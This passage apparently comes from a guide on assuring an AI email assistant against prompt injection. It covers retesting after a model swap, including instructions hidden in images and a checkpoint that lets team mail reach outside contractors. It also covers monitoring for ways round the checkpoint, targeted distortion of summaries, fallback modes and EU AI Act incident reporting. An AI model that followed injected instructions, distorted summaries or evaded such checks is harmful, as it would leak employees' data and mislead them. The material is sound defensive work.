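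| Newly discovered attack | The assumption that testers tried the strongest methods | An adapted version of the attack, against the whole assistant |
| New group of users | The reasons for leaving some threats out | The threat model, and tests in which a user is the attacker |

A newly discovered attack is the easiest to overlook because the system has not changed, so no release process will prompt a review. Somebody has to follow the research and decide whether each new method could work against the assistant.

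Replacing the model is usually the change that requires the most retesting. Suppose the supplier replaces the assistant's model with one that scores better on injection tests and can read images. The old model read only text, so none of the 29 campaigns hid an instruction in a picture. After the update, an attacker can hide one in a picture in a message that a known contact forwards. For attacks through images, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate therefore goes from 9.8% back to 100%, the bound for a test with no trials. The supplier's better score doesn't lower this bound unless its tests included images in forwarded mail. For attacks through text, the old campaigns measured how often the old model failed, and the new one may fail on different messages.

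Replacing the model can invalidate the case for sending, even though its argument doesn't rely on the model. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to "send this to the project team". The old model always looked up each member and wrote individual addresses. The new model uses the team's mailing list, which has a company address but includes two outside contractors. The checkpoint lets the message through because it is going to a company address that the employee named, so the contractors receive text that the employee never approved for outsiders.

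That flaw was in the checkpoint from the beginning. Two engineers overlooked it, and the campaigns couldn't reveal it as long as the model never used mailing lists. So even when a claim in theory holds "whatever the model writes", the company should compare a new model's requests with the old one's and look closely at any new kind of request.

The company can start by replaying every attack that has ever worked, which takes a few hours, and reject the new model if any of them succeeds. If none does, the model still has to go through the full test campaigns, because old attacks don't reliably predict what a new attacker will find.

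None of this helps if the supplier switches models without telling the company, as Yang's provider sometimes did. The software should compare the version recorded for each call with the approved one and stop using the model if they differ. The contract should require the supplier to give notice of changes and keep the old version available long enough for the company to test the new one. For high-risk systems, the European Parliament and Council now require a written agreement that specifies the information and technical access a supplier will provide. The rule exempts suppliers of free open-source components other than general-purpose models, although the attacks on LiteLLM show that an open-source component can do as much damage as a bad model.

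### Monitoring, repair and fallback

Retesting covers changes the owner knows about, and monitoring is for the rest. For the email assistant, useful signals include refused messages, unusual numbers of approval requests, tools that aren't in the threat model, and changes to the approved list. A sudden drop in refusals deserves as much attention as a rise, because it may mean someone has found a way round the checkpoint.

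Distorted summaries leave no such trace, so someone has to compare summaries with the original mail. Random checks are good at finding common mistakes but are likely to miss a targeted attack. If the assistant writes 10,000 summaries a week and an attacker has distorted one, checking 50 at random has a 0.5% chance of finding it. It is better to concentrate on summaries an attacker would want to change, such as those about payments, and to make it easy for employees to report any that look wrong.

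The Act makes a monitoring plan part of the technical documentation for high-risk systems. The 2026 amendment requires the Commission to publish guidance and a template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply. A provider who waits for the template will have little time to try out the plan.

When monitoring finds a real weakness, engineers can often choose between patching the surrounding software and retraining the model. To fix the mailing-list flaw, they could make the checkpoint expand every list and check each member. That might take a day, and they could review the change line by line. They would then repeat the tests in steps 2 and 3, but the summary campaigns would remain valid as long as the patch doesn't change what the model reads or writes.

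Retraining takes longer than patching, changes the model's behaviour in ways nobody can list, and requires repeating every test that depended on the model. It may also fix only the attack that prompted it, as happened with KataGo. A patch is therefore the better first choice where ordinary code can block the harmful action. Retraining is for weaknesses that code can't block, such as a tendency to let one message influence the summary of another, and the owner should treat the retrained model as a new one.

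The assistant also needs a safe way to keep working during the repair. The company could define three fallback modes:

- **Drafts only.** The assistant reads and writes as usual, but the employee sends every message by hand. This suits a suspected flaw in the checkpoint.
- **Listing only.** The assistant shows senders and subjects without summaries. This suits an attack that distorts text.
- **Off.** The company cancels the assistant's credentials. This suits tampering with the model or the software around it.

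Ordinary code should switch the assistant to drafts, since a compromised model can't be relied on to restrict itself. The company should also decide who may order a switch and how quickly, so that an alert doesn't go unheeded, as one did at OpenAI before the July 2026 incident. An on-call engineer is more likely to order the switch in time if they don't need permission and won't be blamed for a false alarm.

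Fallback modes need testing too, because a switch that nobody has tried for a year may not work when it is needed. An attacker might trigger a fallback mode to disrupt the company, so the less drastic modes should leave employees able to do most of their work. The company should return to normal only after it has new evidence for the step that failed, because an attack that has stopped can start again.

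Article 73 of the AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, such as deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. Providers generally have up to 15 days after learning of an incident, but only 10 days for a death and 2 days for the most widespread cases or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They normally report to the national market surveillance authority. Under the 2026 amendment, they report to the EU's AI Office for certain systems, including many where the same company developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it.

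Many security failures won't meet that definition. If the assistant sent a draft contract to a contractor, the company might have no duty to notify the authorities under the AI Act, though data-protection law or a customer's contract could still require notice. The company should set its own, lower threshold for telling the supplier and the people affected. The internal report should record the model version, the tools and the exact input, since nobody can reproduce the failure without them. It should also identify which step of the assurance case turned out to be false. The company should then tell everyone who relied on the claim that it is withdrawn until there is new evidence for that step.
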